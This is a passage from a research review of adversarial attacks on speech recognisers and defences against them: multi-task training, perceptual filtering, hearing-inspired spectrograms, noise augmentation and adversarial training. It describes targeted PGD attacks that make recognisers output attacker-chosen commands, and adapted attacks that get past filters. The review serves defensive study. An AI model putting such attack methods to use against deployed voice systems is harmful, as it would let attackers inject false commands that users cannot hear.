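Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, gave the idea both a theorem and experimental support. The theorem concerns an attacker who tries to raise the average loss over M tasks. Let rᵢ be the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the input. The attacker follows the average gradient,

R = (1/M) · (r₁ + … + r_M),

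and for a small L2 budget the damage is roughly proportional to the length of R. If the gradients are independent, have mean zero and vary equally, they partly cancel, and the typical length of R shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Four such tasks would halve the damage to the average loss. Correlated tasks cancel less. If every pair of gradients has a correlation of 0.5, four tasks reduce the damage by only about 21%.

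The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who targets only one task, since that attacker follows rᵢ alone and nothing cancels. Mao and colleagues tested this case experimentally on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. They used 11 tasks, including depth estimation, edge detection and segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a type of object. For each main task they trained ten networks, each with a different second task, and attacked only the main task, using 50 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 4/255.

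The second task helped in 90 of the 110 pairs, and the average relative improvement was 10.23%. The absolute gains were often small. The segmentation network scored 13.4 out of 100 under attack when trained alone, and the average gain of 14% raises that to only about 15.3. The results also varied a lot between pairs. Adding segmentation improved one form of depth estimation by 59% under attack, while adding shading prediction made another form 17% worse.

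*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study more broadly, with 935 combinations of Taskonomy tasks, and concluded that adding tasks can give a false sense of robustness. It confirmed the benefit for L2 attacks with a small budget, but the benefit was not reliable for L∞ attacks or for budgets above 4/255. With two larger encoders, ResNet50 and ResNet152, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than the corresponding single-task networks.

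They sometimes claim more than their data support. They write that, under L∞ attacks, single-task networks were no more vulnerable than multi-task ones for any task. But in their results for pairs of five tasks, adding a second task reduced vulnerability to single-task PGD in 11 of 20 cases. It always helped when the main task was finding edges or estimating the direction of surfaces, and never when it was segmentation. It is fair to call the benefit unreliable, but not to say there was none.

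Differences in setup could also explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. In the Taskonomy pairs, Mao and colleagues weighted the main task at 1 and the second task at 0.1 or 0.01, and they used a perturbation budget of 4/255. Ghamizi and colleagues normally weighted the tasks equally and used a budget of 8/255.

When Ghamizi and colleagues adjusted the weights, the networks at first looked much more robust. PGD raised the error of one edge-finding network by 12.9 times its normal value with equal weights, but by only 6.4 times with adjusted weights. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, raised it by 135 and 126 times respectively. Most of the apparent protection had come from gradients that ordinary PGD could not follow well. Ghamizi and colleagues advise choosing auxiliary tasks that are hard to attack, since an easily attacked one can make the whole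 network worse.

Das and Chau cite both studies as evidence that multi-task learning has had some success in vision. This is a generous reading of Ghamizi and colleagues, whose main result is a warning about the approach.

### The recogniser and its three heads

Das and Chau started from a publicly available recogniser with a conformer encoder, which is a transformer with added convolutional layers. The encoder has 12 blocks and produces a sequence of 512-dimensional vectors. Two heads turn these vectors into text, one using CTC and the other an attention decoder. Das and Chau added a third head that averages the vectors over the whole clip and classifies the speaker's accent from the average.

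The training loss has two adjustable weights:

L = λ_A · [ λ_C · L_CTC + (1 − λ_C) · L_decoder ] + (1 − λ_A) · L_accent.

λ_A is the share of the loss that goes to transcription, and λ_C divides that share between the two transcribing heads. With λ_A = 0.7 and λ_C = 0.5, the CTC and decoder losses each get a weight of 0.35 and the accent loss gets 0.3. Setting λ_A = 1 removes the accent task. Setting λ_C to 1 or 0 as well leaves only CTC or only the decoder, and these are the two single-task baselines.

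They trained each version for up to 30 passes through about 260,000 English clips of speakers with US and Indian accents from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings. They tested on about 1,000 other clips. Because the starting model already had both a CTC head and a decoder, even the single-task baselines began with an encoder that had been trained with both. The comparison is therefore between kinds of further training, and it could understate or overstate the effect of training on one task from the beginning.

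The user can also choose how to produce the transcript. One option is to combine the scores of the CTC head and the decoder, usually with the same λ_C as in training. Another is to train with CTC but transcribe with only the decoder. This second option mattered more than anything else in the study.

### The attack

The attacker has full access to the recogniser and tries to make it produce a chosen false transcript. Das and Chau used targeted PGD with an L2 budget of 2.0 and a step size of 0.05, and recorded the results after 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 steps. Forty steps in a straight line would reach the edge of the budget, so most of the steps refine the perturbation within that budget.

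A fixed L2 budget allows relatively more noise in short or quiet clips. For example, a five-second clip at 16,000 samples per second, with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, would have an L2 length of about 14. A perturbation of length 2.0 would then give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 17 dB. The noise would be much louder than in the transfer attacks by Olivier and colleagues, which used a ratio of 30 dB. Das and Chau call the limit of 2.0 extremely strong and say that larger perturbations would take the audio outside natural constraints.

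The attacker targets only the heads that produce the transcript. If the user drops the CTC head, the attacker lowers the decoder's loss on the false text and ignores the CTC and accent heads. Because the attacker doesn't have to fool the accent classifier, the cancellation in Mao and colleagues' theorem can't protect the transcript. Any benefit from an unused head must come through the shared encoder and how the decoder learned to use it.

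### Scoring an attack by the attacker's words

Das and Chau score attacks by adversarially targeted word error rate (AdvTWER), the word error rate of the transcript measured against the attacker's target text. A higher value means the attack did worse. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) had already scored targeted attacks this way in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*.

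For example, a speaker says "close the front door" and the attacker wants the recogniser to output "lorem ipsum dolor sit". If the recogniser outputs "lorem ipsum door sit", one of the attacker's four words is wrong and AdvTWER is 25%. If it outputs the correct transcript, all four are wrong and AdvTWER is 100%. Like ordinary WER, AdvTWER can exceed 100%. The output "please close the front door" would score 125%.

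A transcript can have a high AdvTWER and still be wrong. Four words of gibberish would also score 100%. Das and Chau say they saw equivalent trends in the ordinary word error rate under attack, but they give no figures. An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread over the clips. An AdvTWER of 67% could mean that every attack got about a third of its words into the transcript, or that a third of the attacks worked perfectly and the rest failed. The difference matters to someone worried about false voice commands.

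The target transcripts were lorem ipsum-style placeholder text, which shares few words with English. An attention decoder, unlike CTC, bases each output partly on its earlier outputs, so one trained on English may be unlikely to produce pseudo-Latin whatever the audio contains. The choice of targets could therefore explain some of the decoder's advantage over CTC in these tests, and an attacker might find it easier to make the decoder output an ordinary English command.

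### Results

The table gives AdvTWER for the baselines and the main combinations. Where Das and Chau tried several weights, the rows use λ_C = 0.5 for CTC and an accent weight of 0.3.

| Heads in training | Heads producing the transcript | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 37.53% | 15.19% | 8.99% | 7.14% |
| Decoder | Decoder | 93.35% | 72.31% | 57.57% | 49.79% |
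| CTC and decoder | Both | 61.55% | 37.49% | 26.09% | 20.40% |
| CTC and decoder | Decoder | 99.95% | 81.29% | 68.45% | 63.29% |
| Decoder and accent | Decoder | 97.60% | 78.07% | 65.24% | 57.75% |
| All three | Decoder | 100.65% | 85.06% | 73.70% | 67.04% |

The recogniser trained with all three heads did best at 2,000 steps, at 67.04%. Das and Chau's headline gains for this result are 17.25 percentage points over the decoder alone and 59.90 over CTC alone. Using a decoder instead of CTC, with no second task in the further training, accounts for 42.65 of the 59.90 points, so the fair measure of multi-task learning is the 17.25-point gain over the decoder.

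Most of that gain doesn't require the accent task. Adding only CTC during training raised AdvTWER from 49.79% to 63.29%, and adding the accent task raised it another 3.75 points. This doesn't quite fit the study's emphasis on what it calls semantically diverse tasks, since CTC and the decoder both learn to produce the same transcript.

On unaltered speech, the word error rate was 20.85% for CTC alone and 16.62% for the decoder alone. A recogniser trained with the decoder and an accent weight of 0.2 did slightly better, at 15.86%. This is consistent with the non-robust features account, which allows robustness without a loss of accuracy when robust cues carry enough information, and the accent labels may have helped the encoder to handle different pronunciations. But this version was only slightly more robust than the baseline, scoring 51.23%. Das and Chau don't give the clean error rate of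 the three-head recogniser that scored 67.04%, so it is unclear whether the most robust version lost accuracy on unaltered speech.

### Where the benefit disappears

Using the CTC head to produce the transcript removes the benefit entirely. After 2,000 steps, the recognisers that combined CTC and decoder scores had an AdvTWER of 19.22%, 20.40% and 36.99% for λ_C of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, all much worse than the decoder alone. Recognisers with both heads often combine their scores, so a developer who added a CTC loss for robustness but kept the usual way of producing text would end up with a more vulnerable system.

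Das and Chau suggest the cause is CTC's known tendency to produce peaky outputs, with short spikes of very high confidence among blanks. An attacker who creates such spikes could outweigh the decoder in the combined score. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it doesn't obviously explain why the mixture with the most weight on CTC was the hardest of the three to attack.

The accent task also failed in some settings. The next table gives results at 2,000 steps for recognisers trained with the decoder and the accent head, without CTC.

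| Accent weight | 0 (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTWER | 49.79% | 47.28% | 51.23% | 57.75% | 55.61% | 50.43% |

An accent weight of 0.1 did worse than the baseline at all four step counts. Das and Chau conclude that the weight should be neither too small nor too large. But they picked 0.3 because it did well in this comparison, which used the test clips, so 57.75% probably makes the accent task look more helpful than it is. Averaged over the five weights, the gain is only 2.7 points.

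With λ_C = 0.3, adding the accent task to CTC and the decoder lowered AdvTWER from 60.15% to 56.57%, which was slightly worse than the 57.75% for the decoder with accent and no CTC. With λ_C at 0.5 and 0.7, adding accent raised AdvTWER by 3.75 and 5.23 points, respectively.

### Which gains are likely to be real

Das and Chau report one result for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. With about 1,000 test clips, the choice of clips should shift an average by only a point or two, but networks trained from different random seeds can differ by more than that. The reversals of two to four points suggest that differences of this size mean little, and the extra 3.75 points from the accent task fall within that range.

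The benefit of the CTC loss is more convincing because it appears across many settings. Das and Chau tested twelve recognisers with the decoder alone. The six that also trained with CTC averaged 62.2% at 2,000 steps, and the six without it averaged 52.0%, with little overlap between the groups. These are not true repeats, since the weights vary, but chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap across twelve networks.

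This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect from the advice of Ghamizi and colleagues, who recommend auxiliary tasks that are hard to attack. CTC was by far the easiest head to attack in the speech experiments, yet it gave the larger gain as long as it was not used for the final transcript. One possible but untested reason is that CTC ties the encoder's activations closely to the sound at each moment, so an attacker has to alter more of them to steer the decoder. Whether Ghamizi and colleagues' warning about L∞ attacks and larger encoders applies to speech is also unknown, because Das and Chau tested only one architecture and one L2 budget.

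### Slower attacks or robust features

The protection also weakens as the attack continues. The three-head recogniser's AdvTWER fell from 100.65% at 500 steps to 67.04% at 2,000, with almost seven points of that drop in the last 500 steps. Its lead over the decoder alone grew from 7 points at 500 steps to 17 at 2,000, though more and more slowly.

By interpolation, the decoder alone reaches 67% after roughly 1,180 steps, so with the extra tasks the attacker needed about 1.7 times as many steps to get the same result. This helps if computing time limits the attacker, but an attacker with more time can continue. The figures don't show whether the two recognisers would then settle at different levels or end up equally vulnerable.

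This distinction matters because a robust feature is defined by the worst change within the budget, not by the change that an attack finds in a given number of steps. Extra tasks could slow PGD by making the gradient less helpful, without removing any of the harmful perturbations. Two results from image research are good reason to check for this. The adjusted task weights of Ghamizi and colleagues protected networks against ordinary PGD but not against Auto-PGD, and the altered training data of Tsilivis and colleagues failed in a similar way under AutoAttack. Das and Chau varied the number of steps but didn't try a different loss function, perturbations from another recogniser or an attack that adapts its step size.

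The paper's results also contain evidence against the idea that the encoder learned robust features. The recogniser trained with CTC and the decoder at λ_C = 0.5 scored 63.29% when the decoder alone produced the transcript and 20.40% when both heads did. Both cases used the same encoder and perturbation budget. An attacker could therefore change the encoder's activations enough to get roughly 80% of the target words into the combined transcript. If the encoder had passed on only features that survive any small change, the CTC head should have been much harder to fool too. It seems more likely that the encoder still carried many fragile cues and that the decoder had become harder to steer with them.

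A fairly simple experiment could test whether multi-task training makes a recogniser's features more robust. A researcher would freeze the encoders from the single-task and multi-task recognisers, train identical new heads on each, and test them against several kinds of attack. If the multi-task encoder has more robust features, the heads trained on it should be somewhat harder to fool. The researcher could also train a multi-task recogniser with a randomly assigned accent label for each speaker. If random labels protect the transcript as well as real ones do, the benefit comes from a general effect of extra training losses rather than from cues useful for both transcription and accent recognition.

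Das and Chau also don't compare their method with adversarial training, which they describe as extremely computationally intensive. In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) had already used adversarial training on a recogniser with the same two kinds of transcribing head. But they measured ordinary word error rate under a one-step, untargeted attack, so their figures can't provide this comparison. Without a direct comparison, it is hard to judge whether multi-task learning is the reasonable middle ground that Das and Chau hope for.

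### Later work

There appears to be no published replication of the experiment as of October 2026. The closest follow-up in speech is *Multitask Learning from Augmented Auxiliary Data for Improving Speech Emotion Recognition*, also from 2022. It describes a network that identifies a speaker's emotion and, as a second task, which artificial change the researchers had made to the clip. The paper reports better results than earlier models under one-step and repeated gradient attacks. But choosing one emotion for a whole clip is much simpler than transcribing a sentence, and the earlier models came from other studies and differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second task.

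*Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that research on attacking multi-task models in general was still scarce. In vision, some researchers have added extra tasks to adversarial training rather than replacing it with them. Mao and colleagues tried this on street scenes, where the second task raised the segmentation score under their strongest attack from 17.05 to 19.45. *GAT* (2023), which also combines the two, reports 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, ahead of eight other forms of adversarial training. These results suggest that extra tasks can improve a defence that already works, a more modest role than Das and Chau give them.

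Recent speech research has mostly been on other topics, such as neural audio codecs, which *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) examines. Replicating *Hear No Evil* would take relatively little work, since the starting model, the recordings and the attack software are all public. Even three training runs for each setting would give much clearer evidence of whether the accent task helps at all.

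## Other ways to steer speech recognisers toward robust features

Das and Chau tried to make a recogniser learn robust features by adding tasks to its training. Other researchers have changed the sound that reaches the recogniser, the recordings it trains on, or the training objective. Most of these methods make at least some attacks harder, but it is much less clear that they reduce a recogniser's reliance on non-robust features. An attack can also fail because it wasn't designed to get past the defence or because the gradient it uses is unreliable.

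In an adapted attack, the attacker takes the defence into account. Suppose a filter F processes the sound before it reaches the recogniser. An attacker who ignores the filter looks for a perturbation δ that lowers L(θ, x + δ, t), the loss for the target text t. An adapted attack lowers L(θ, F(x + δ), t) instead. If F removes everything above 7,000 Hz, any part of the perturbation above that frequency has no effect, so the adapted attack keeps the whole perturbation below it.

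Even an adapted attack can fail because it has no useful gradient to follow, so failure is weak evidence about which features the recogniser uses. An attack that still succeeds but needs a louder perturbation is better evidence, because its success shows that the search worked.

### Removing fast changes from the signal

Adversarial perturbations of speech often lie at high frequencies. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, therefore removed fast changes from the sound before training and testing. One of their tools was a low-pass filter that cuts frequencies above about 7,000 Hz. The other was slow feature analysis, which finds the combination of inputs that varies most slowly over time:

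1. Pair each sample of the recording with the next one, giving x₀ and x₁.
2. Add their squares and their product, which makes five values: x₀, x₁, x₀², x₀x₁ and x₁².
3. Shift, rescale and recombine these values so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated.
4. Find the weighted sum y, also with variance 1, that minimises the average of (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)².
5. Use y in place of the original recording.

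The condition on the variance rules out a constant output, which would be the slowest signal but carry no information. Without the squares and the product, the slowest combination for ordinary speech would be the sum of the two neighbouring samples, which is a mild low-pass filter. At 16,000 samples per second, averaging neighbours keeps 98% of the amplitude of a 1,000 Hz tone but only 20% of a 7,000 Hz tone. The two tools therefore probably have similar effects.

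Pizarro and colleagues tested them on a small recogniser for spoken digits. The attacker's targets were random strings of one to five digits. They trained five networks for each setting and averaged the results. The last two columns of the table give AdvTWER, so higher values are better for the defender.

| Processing in training | WER on unaltered speech | AdvTWER, processing skipped in testing | AdvTWER, processing applied in testing |
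|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 10.46% | – |
| Slow features | 2.28% | 12.66% | 43.50% |
| Low-pass filter | 0.80% | 11.78% | 44.32% |
| Both | 2.21% | 9.99% | 94.14% |

The low-pass filter raised AdvTWER fourfold with almost no loss of accuracy, but the third column is hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks learned robust features. When the researchers skipped the processing during testing, the networks trained on processed sound were about as easy to attack as the ordinary one. Nearly all of the protection came from the filter disrupting the finished perturbation, and the researchers left attacks adapted to the filter for future work. Blocking the attack also doesn't guarantee a correct transcript. In their example, the speaker says "five seven", the attacker aims for "eight six five", and the recogniser outputs "five five" after either kind of processing.

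Two of the same researchers later worked on a defence that leaves the learned features almost unchanged. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) randomly vary the numerical precision of the recogniser's calculations each time it transcribes. They report that this makes attacks less likely to succeed across several recognisers and languages, and offers some resistance to attacks adapted to it. This defence can work only if many adversarial examples are so finely tuned that a change in rounding spoils them. Even if it works, the recogniser may still be using fragile cues.

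### Removing sound that people can't hear

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) drew directly on the work of Ilyas and colleagues. They reasoned that a recogniser, like an image classifier, will use any predictive pattern in its data, including sound that people can't hear. An attacker can then hide a perturbation in that sound. They aimed to force the attacker to make an audible noise, rather than to prevent every attack.

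They used the model of hearing from the MPEG-1 audio standard, which gives a threshold H for each moment and frequency. The threshold rises near a loud sound, in both frequency and time, to allow for masking. If S is the level of the recording at that point, the filter deletes the component when

S ≤ H + Φ.

With Φ = 0, it deletes only sound that the model predicts people can't hear. Larger values also delete some audible sound. The researchers added a band-pass filter that keeps frequencies from 200 to 7,000 Hz, then trained a recogniser from Kaldi, a widely used speech toolkit, on about 81 hours of filtered speech.

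Their adapted attack passed gradients through both filters and had no limit on the size of the perturbation, though it tried to keep the noise low. The target was always "send secret financial report", and an attack counts as successful in the table only if the transcript matched this exactly. The table combines results from four step sizes by using the quietest successful attack on each recording. The noise level is SNR averaged over 16-millisecond segments. A negative value means the perturbation has more energy than the speech.

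| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Mean SNR of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

The row for Φ = 0 is the easiest to interpret. Every attack still succeeded, but the perturbations were about 2.4 dB louder, or roughly a third greater in amplitude, which is a real but modest gain in robustness. WER on unaltered speech was slightly higher, at 6.10% against 5.90% for the ordinary recogniser.

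The more dramatic results are weaker than they look. The paper's headline figure, an average of 24.33 dB of added noise, comes from comparing attacks at Φ = 12, where only two succeeded, with a noise-hiding attack on the ordinary recogniser. At Φ = 14, every attack failed. But as Eisenhofer and colleagues point out, an attacker with no limit on the perturbation can always replace the recording with the spoken command, which this recogniser would normally transcribe correctly (its WER was 7.83%). Successful perturbations must therefore have existed at Φ = 14, and the attack failed to find them.

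A likely reason is that the attack sets the gradient to zero wherever the filter deletes a component, so the gradient doesn't indicate that making the component louder would carry it past the threshold. Larger steps might cross the threshold by accident, and they did work better. At Φ = 6, the attack succeeded on 10 recordings with the smallest step size and 43 with the largest.

The band-pass filter alone gave little protection against the adapted attack. With a band of 300 to 7,000 Hz, 18 of 20 attacks succeeded. Narrowing the band to 300 to 3,000 Hz reduced that to 11 of 20, but the perturbations were about as loud. Pizarro and colleagues' low-pass filter also cut off at 7,000 Hz. The recognisers and tasks differ, but this is good reason to doubt that their fourfold gain would hold against an attacker who knew about the filter.

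When Eisenhofer and colleagues removed the inaudible sound from the test recordings, the ordinary recogniser's WER rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. The recogniser trained on filtered speech had a WER of 6.10% on filtered recordings and only slightly higher, 6.33%, on unfiltered ones. The researchers conclude that ordinary recognisers rely on signals that people can't hear.

That is plausible, and few other speech experiments test for fragile cues in unaltered recordings. But a recogniser may also make more errors because filtered sound is unlike its training data. Training a new recogniser without the inaudible sound is a better way to measure how useful that sound is. With no band-pass filter, doing so raised WER from 5.90% to 6.50%, a difference of a few dozen words in about 42 minutes of test speech. So the inaudible sound seems to contain, at most, a little information that the audible sound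 lacks.

### Spectrograms modelled on hearing

Most recognisers, including Whisper, take a log-mel spectrogram as input. It gives the logarithm of the energy in a set of frequency bands, spaced roughly as people perceive pitch. In *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, Shah and Raj (2024) instead trained a new recogniser on each of several spectrograms that imitate hearing more closely.

Gammatone filters have a shape modelled on the response of the inner ear. The gammatone spectrogram uses them for its bands and takes the cube root of the energy instead of the logarithm. The frequency-masked spectrogram deletes components that a louder neighbour would make inaudible, much as Eisenhofer and colleagues did. The third design, the difference-of-gammatones spectrogram, imitates lateral suppression, in which sound at one frequency weakens the ear's response to frequencies nearby. For each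 band it subtracts a wide gammatone filter from a narrow one:

D = G_narrow − G_wide.

Because the weights of each filter add up to 1, the weights of D add up to 0. D therefore doesn't respond to energy spread evenly over the band and its neighbours. It responds only to peaks that stand out from their surroundings, so an attacker has to create or remove such peaks.

The next table shows results for a small conformer trained on LibriSpeech. The attack is targeted and meant to place its noise where louder sounds mask it, which makes it a suitable test for these designs. A lower SNR means the attacker needed more noise.

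| Spectrogram | WER on unaltered speech | SNR of the attack | AdvTWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 5.25% | 21.3 dB | 6.62% |
| Plain logarithmic, no bands | 4.66% | 15.0 dB | 3.68% |
| Gammatone | 4.65% | 15.2 dB | 13.24% |
| Frequency-masked | 5.71% | 10.8 dB | 19.12% |
| Gammatone with masking | 5.02% | 10.1 dB | 7.35% |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.27% | 8.6 dB | 0.00% |

With the difference of gammatones, the attacker got every word of the target into the transcript, but the perturbation, relative to the speech, was more than four times as large as with log-mel. Clean accuracy was almost the same. Because the attack succeeded, a broken gradient is an unlikely explanation for the difference. This is some of the better evidence that changing a speech recogniser can make its features harder to alter. It comes from only ten recordings, though the larger branchformer network gave a similar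 gap (13.6 against 25.1 dB).

The frequency-masked spectrogram had the highest AdvTWER but not the lowest SNR. Shah and Raj suggest that its abrupt deletions may have disturbed the gradient, a problem that probably also affected Eisenhofer and colleagues' strongest filters.

They also ran untargeted PGD at several noise limits. The difference of gammatones again did best and log-mel worst. The plain logarithmic spectrogram, which includes no model of hearing, unexpectedly came second, ahead of both the gammatone and the frequency-masked designs. Resemblance to human hearing therefore can't be the whole explanation. The designs also differ in the number of inputs and in how they compress loud and quiet sounds, and the study doesn't separate these effects.

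Resistance to attack also did not reliably bring resistance to ordinary noise. On Shah and colleagues' Speech Robust Bench, the small conformer's WER rose by 21.0 points with the difference of gammatones and by 23.7 with log-mel, but with the larger network, log-mel was slightly better on all three speech datasets.

### Training on noisy speech

The easiest way to make a recogniser more robust is to add noise to its training recordings, which many developers already do. The two-feature example suggests that this might also weaken non-robust features. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both measurements, the faint cue x₂ loses most of its consistency, and the best classifier gives it only 2.4 times the weight of x₁, down from 40 times. This classifier is right 89% of the time on unaltered inputs and 76% of the time under an L2 attack of size 0.2, compared with 9% for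 the standard classifier under the same attack.

A recording, however, has far more than two measurements. Random noise spreads over all of them, while an attacker concentrates on the most damaging direction. In n dimensions, white noise of a given Euclidean length has, on average, 1/√n of that length along any one direction. One second of speech has 16,000 samples, so white noise would have to be about 126 times as large as the attack, or 42 dB louder, to be equally strong in the attacker's direction. Noise training should therefore help less against attacks than the two-measurement example suggests.

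Pizzi and colleagues measured how much augmentation helps. They trained four architectures on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: without augmentation, with speed changes of up to 5%, and with speed changes plus background noise and echo. They ran a targeted attack on 300 recordings for each recogniser. The attack uses the gradients of the finished recogniser, so there is no separate defence for the attacker to get round. The table compares training without augmentation to training with all three kinds. The two sequence-to-sequence models differ in vocabulary size and in the language model that helps them choose words.

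| Architecture | WER on noisy speech | Successful attacks | Mean segment SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.39% → 5.12% | 100% → 100% | 18.5 → 18.3 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 5,000 tokens | 19.52% → 11.51% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 9.3 → 6.7 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 1,000 tokens | 21.08% → 14.35% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 19.4 → 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 19.91% → 18.85% | 100% → 100% | 28.9 → 27.6 dB |

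The two architectures that noise training helped most on noisy speech also gained the most resistance to attack. Attacks on them needed perturbations about 36% and 49% larger, which fits the idea that noise training moves a recogniser slightly toward robust features. But most attacks still succeeded, and wav2vec 2.0 and the transformer barely benefited.

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps in every case, which somewhat overstates their results. Speed changes alone made wav2vec 2.0 considerably harder to attack, lowering the SNR to 14.1 dB and doubling the steps needed for a first success, but oddly the gain vanished when they added noise and echo to the same speed changes. They seem to have trained each version only once, so this may be due to chance.

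### How recognisers rank under noise and under attack

If resistance to noise and to attack both came from robust features, recognisers that cope well with noise should also be hard to attack. Shah and colleagues compared a range of public recognisers on both. For difficult listening conditions, such as accents, meetings, echo and background noise, they divided the rise in WER over clean speech by an estimate of how badly the sound had deteriorated, so this score is not a percentage. For attacks, they report the rise in WER itself, in percentage points, averaged over several SNR limits. One attack fits a perturbation to each recording, and the other uses a single perturbation for all of them. Lower scores are better for both noise and attacks.

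| Recogniser (English) | Difficult conditions | Attack on each recording | One perturbation for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Whisper medium | 15.4 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary 1B | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 33.5 | 41.0 | 7.0 |
| HuBERT-XL | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
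| Whisper base | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

The recognisers rank differently in difficult conditions and under each of the two attacks. Wav2vec 2.0 large ranked last in difficult conditions but first against attacks on each recording, and the correlation between those two rankings is about −0.3. Whisper base was the easiest to attack one recording at a time but the hardest to disrupt with a single perturbation.

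The non-robust features account allows for this, since a cue can survive echo and traffic noise but still be disrupted by a small perturbation aimed at it. But the table means that no one should use a recogniser's performance in noise as evidence about its adversarial robustness.

Shah and colleagues find that recognisers trained with CTC resist attacks better than those with an attention decoder. This appears to contradict Das and Chau, whose CTC recogniser was by far the easiest to attack. One difference is the attacker's goal. Shah and colleagues' attacks only have to cause errors, and an attention decoder may turn one wrong word into several. Das and Chau's attacks had to produce a particular text, and the attention decoder may have made this harder because it relies on the words it has already produced.

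But CTC may not be what protects these recognisers. Nvidia's Parakeet comes in a CTC version and a version with RNN-T, an output design suited to live transcription, and the CTC version did slightly worse under attack. The wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models that did well also share self-supervised pretraining on raw audio. The benchmark can't separate the effect of CTC from that of pretraining, and it used PGD without a stronger attack to check whether misleading gradients had made PGD less effective.

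Model size and training data had different effects. Larger recognisers tended to be more robust, while more training data made only a minor difference.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because each step of the attack requires a full forward and backward pass through the network. With a ten-step attack, a batch takes about eleven times as much compute as in standard training.

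Early work limited computation by using the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), Sun, Yeh and colleagues updated a recogniser on each ordinary batch, then shifted every value in the batch's spectrograms by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss, and trained the recogniser on the shifted spectrograms with the correct labels.

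On Aurora-4, a test of speech with added noise and different microphones, average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. The gain was largest for recordings with both problems (18.11% to 14.75%), while WER on clean speech rose from 3.21% to 3.51%. Average WER also fell on the noisy recordings of a second benchmark, CHiME-4, including from 30.55% to 28.82% for real noise.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues also trained the recogniser to imitate one trained on clean speech. This method alone gave a word error rate of 9.70% on Aurora-4. Adding shifts with random signs, as a control, reduced it to 9.48%, while adding adversarial shifts of the same size instead reduced it to 8.50%. The direction of the shift therefore mattered, not just the extra data. Adversarial training may have reduced the weight on faint cues that noise and unfamiliar microphones also disrupt. The small loss on clean speech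 would fit the trade-off in the Gaussian model. But Sun and colleagues never attacked the finished recogniser, so they have no evidence that it was more robust to adversarial examples.

Most recently, Nafez and colleagues wanted to protect private copies of public recognisers against attacks developed on the public originals. Ordinary training on more data doesn't solve the problem. When they fine-tuned on 1,000 hours of Polish speech instead of 30, WER under attack fell by only four or five points, to around 82%.

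Their first idea was to make the training perturbations on the unchanging public model instead of the model being trained. For a small L∞ budget ε, standard adversarial training minimises approximately

L + ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

where L is the private model's loss. This penalises sensitivity in every direction. Training on the public model's perturbations minimises approximately

L + ε · ⟨∇ₓL, u⟩,

where u is the direction in which the public model is most vulnerable. The private model then has to become less sensitive only in that direction, which is an easier task.

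The defence was tested against an adapted attack. The attacker knows the defence and applies it when training a substitute model, which starts from the same public model but uses different data. The attacker then computes the perturbations on the substitute. The table shows WER averaged over Whisper-medium, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, each in Polish and Portuguese.

| Fine-tuning | Unaltered speech | Attack made on the public model | Adapted attack |
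|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 91.4% | – |
| Standard adversarial | 17.2% | 37.6% | – |
| Public model's perturbations | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Public model's and standard perturbations | 16.5% | 28.9% | 45.2% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training on the public model's perturbations appears to be the best defence only when the attacker does not adapt. When the attacker adapts, the word error rate (WER) more than doubles, to 56.7%. Training had made the model less sensitive to one family of perturbations but left other weaknesses in place, as the formula suggests.

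TransferBreaker, the full method, mixes in perturbations made from the gradients of both models, which makes training dearer still. It also adds a penalty to keep the activations for attacked speech close to the public model's activations for the same speech without the attack:

(1/d) · ‖h_private(x + δ) − h_public(x)‖²,

where h stands for a model's list of d activations. This lowered WER under the adapted attack to 43.1%, still nearly three times the error rate on unaltered speech. An attacker with access to the private model itself could presumably do more damage.

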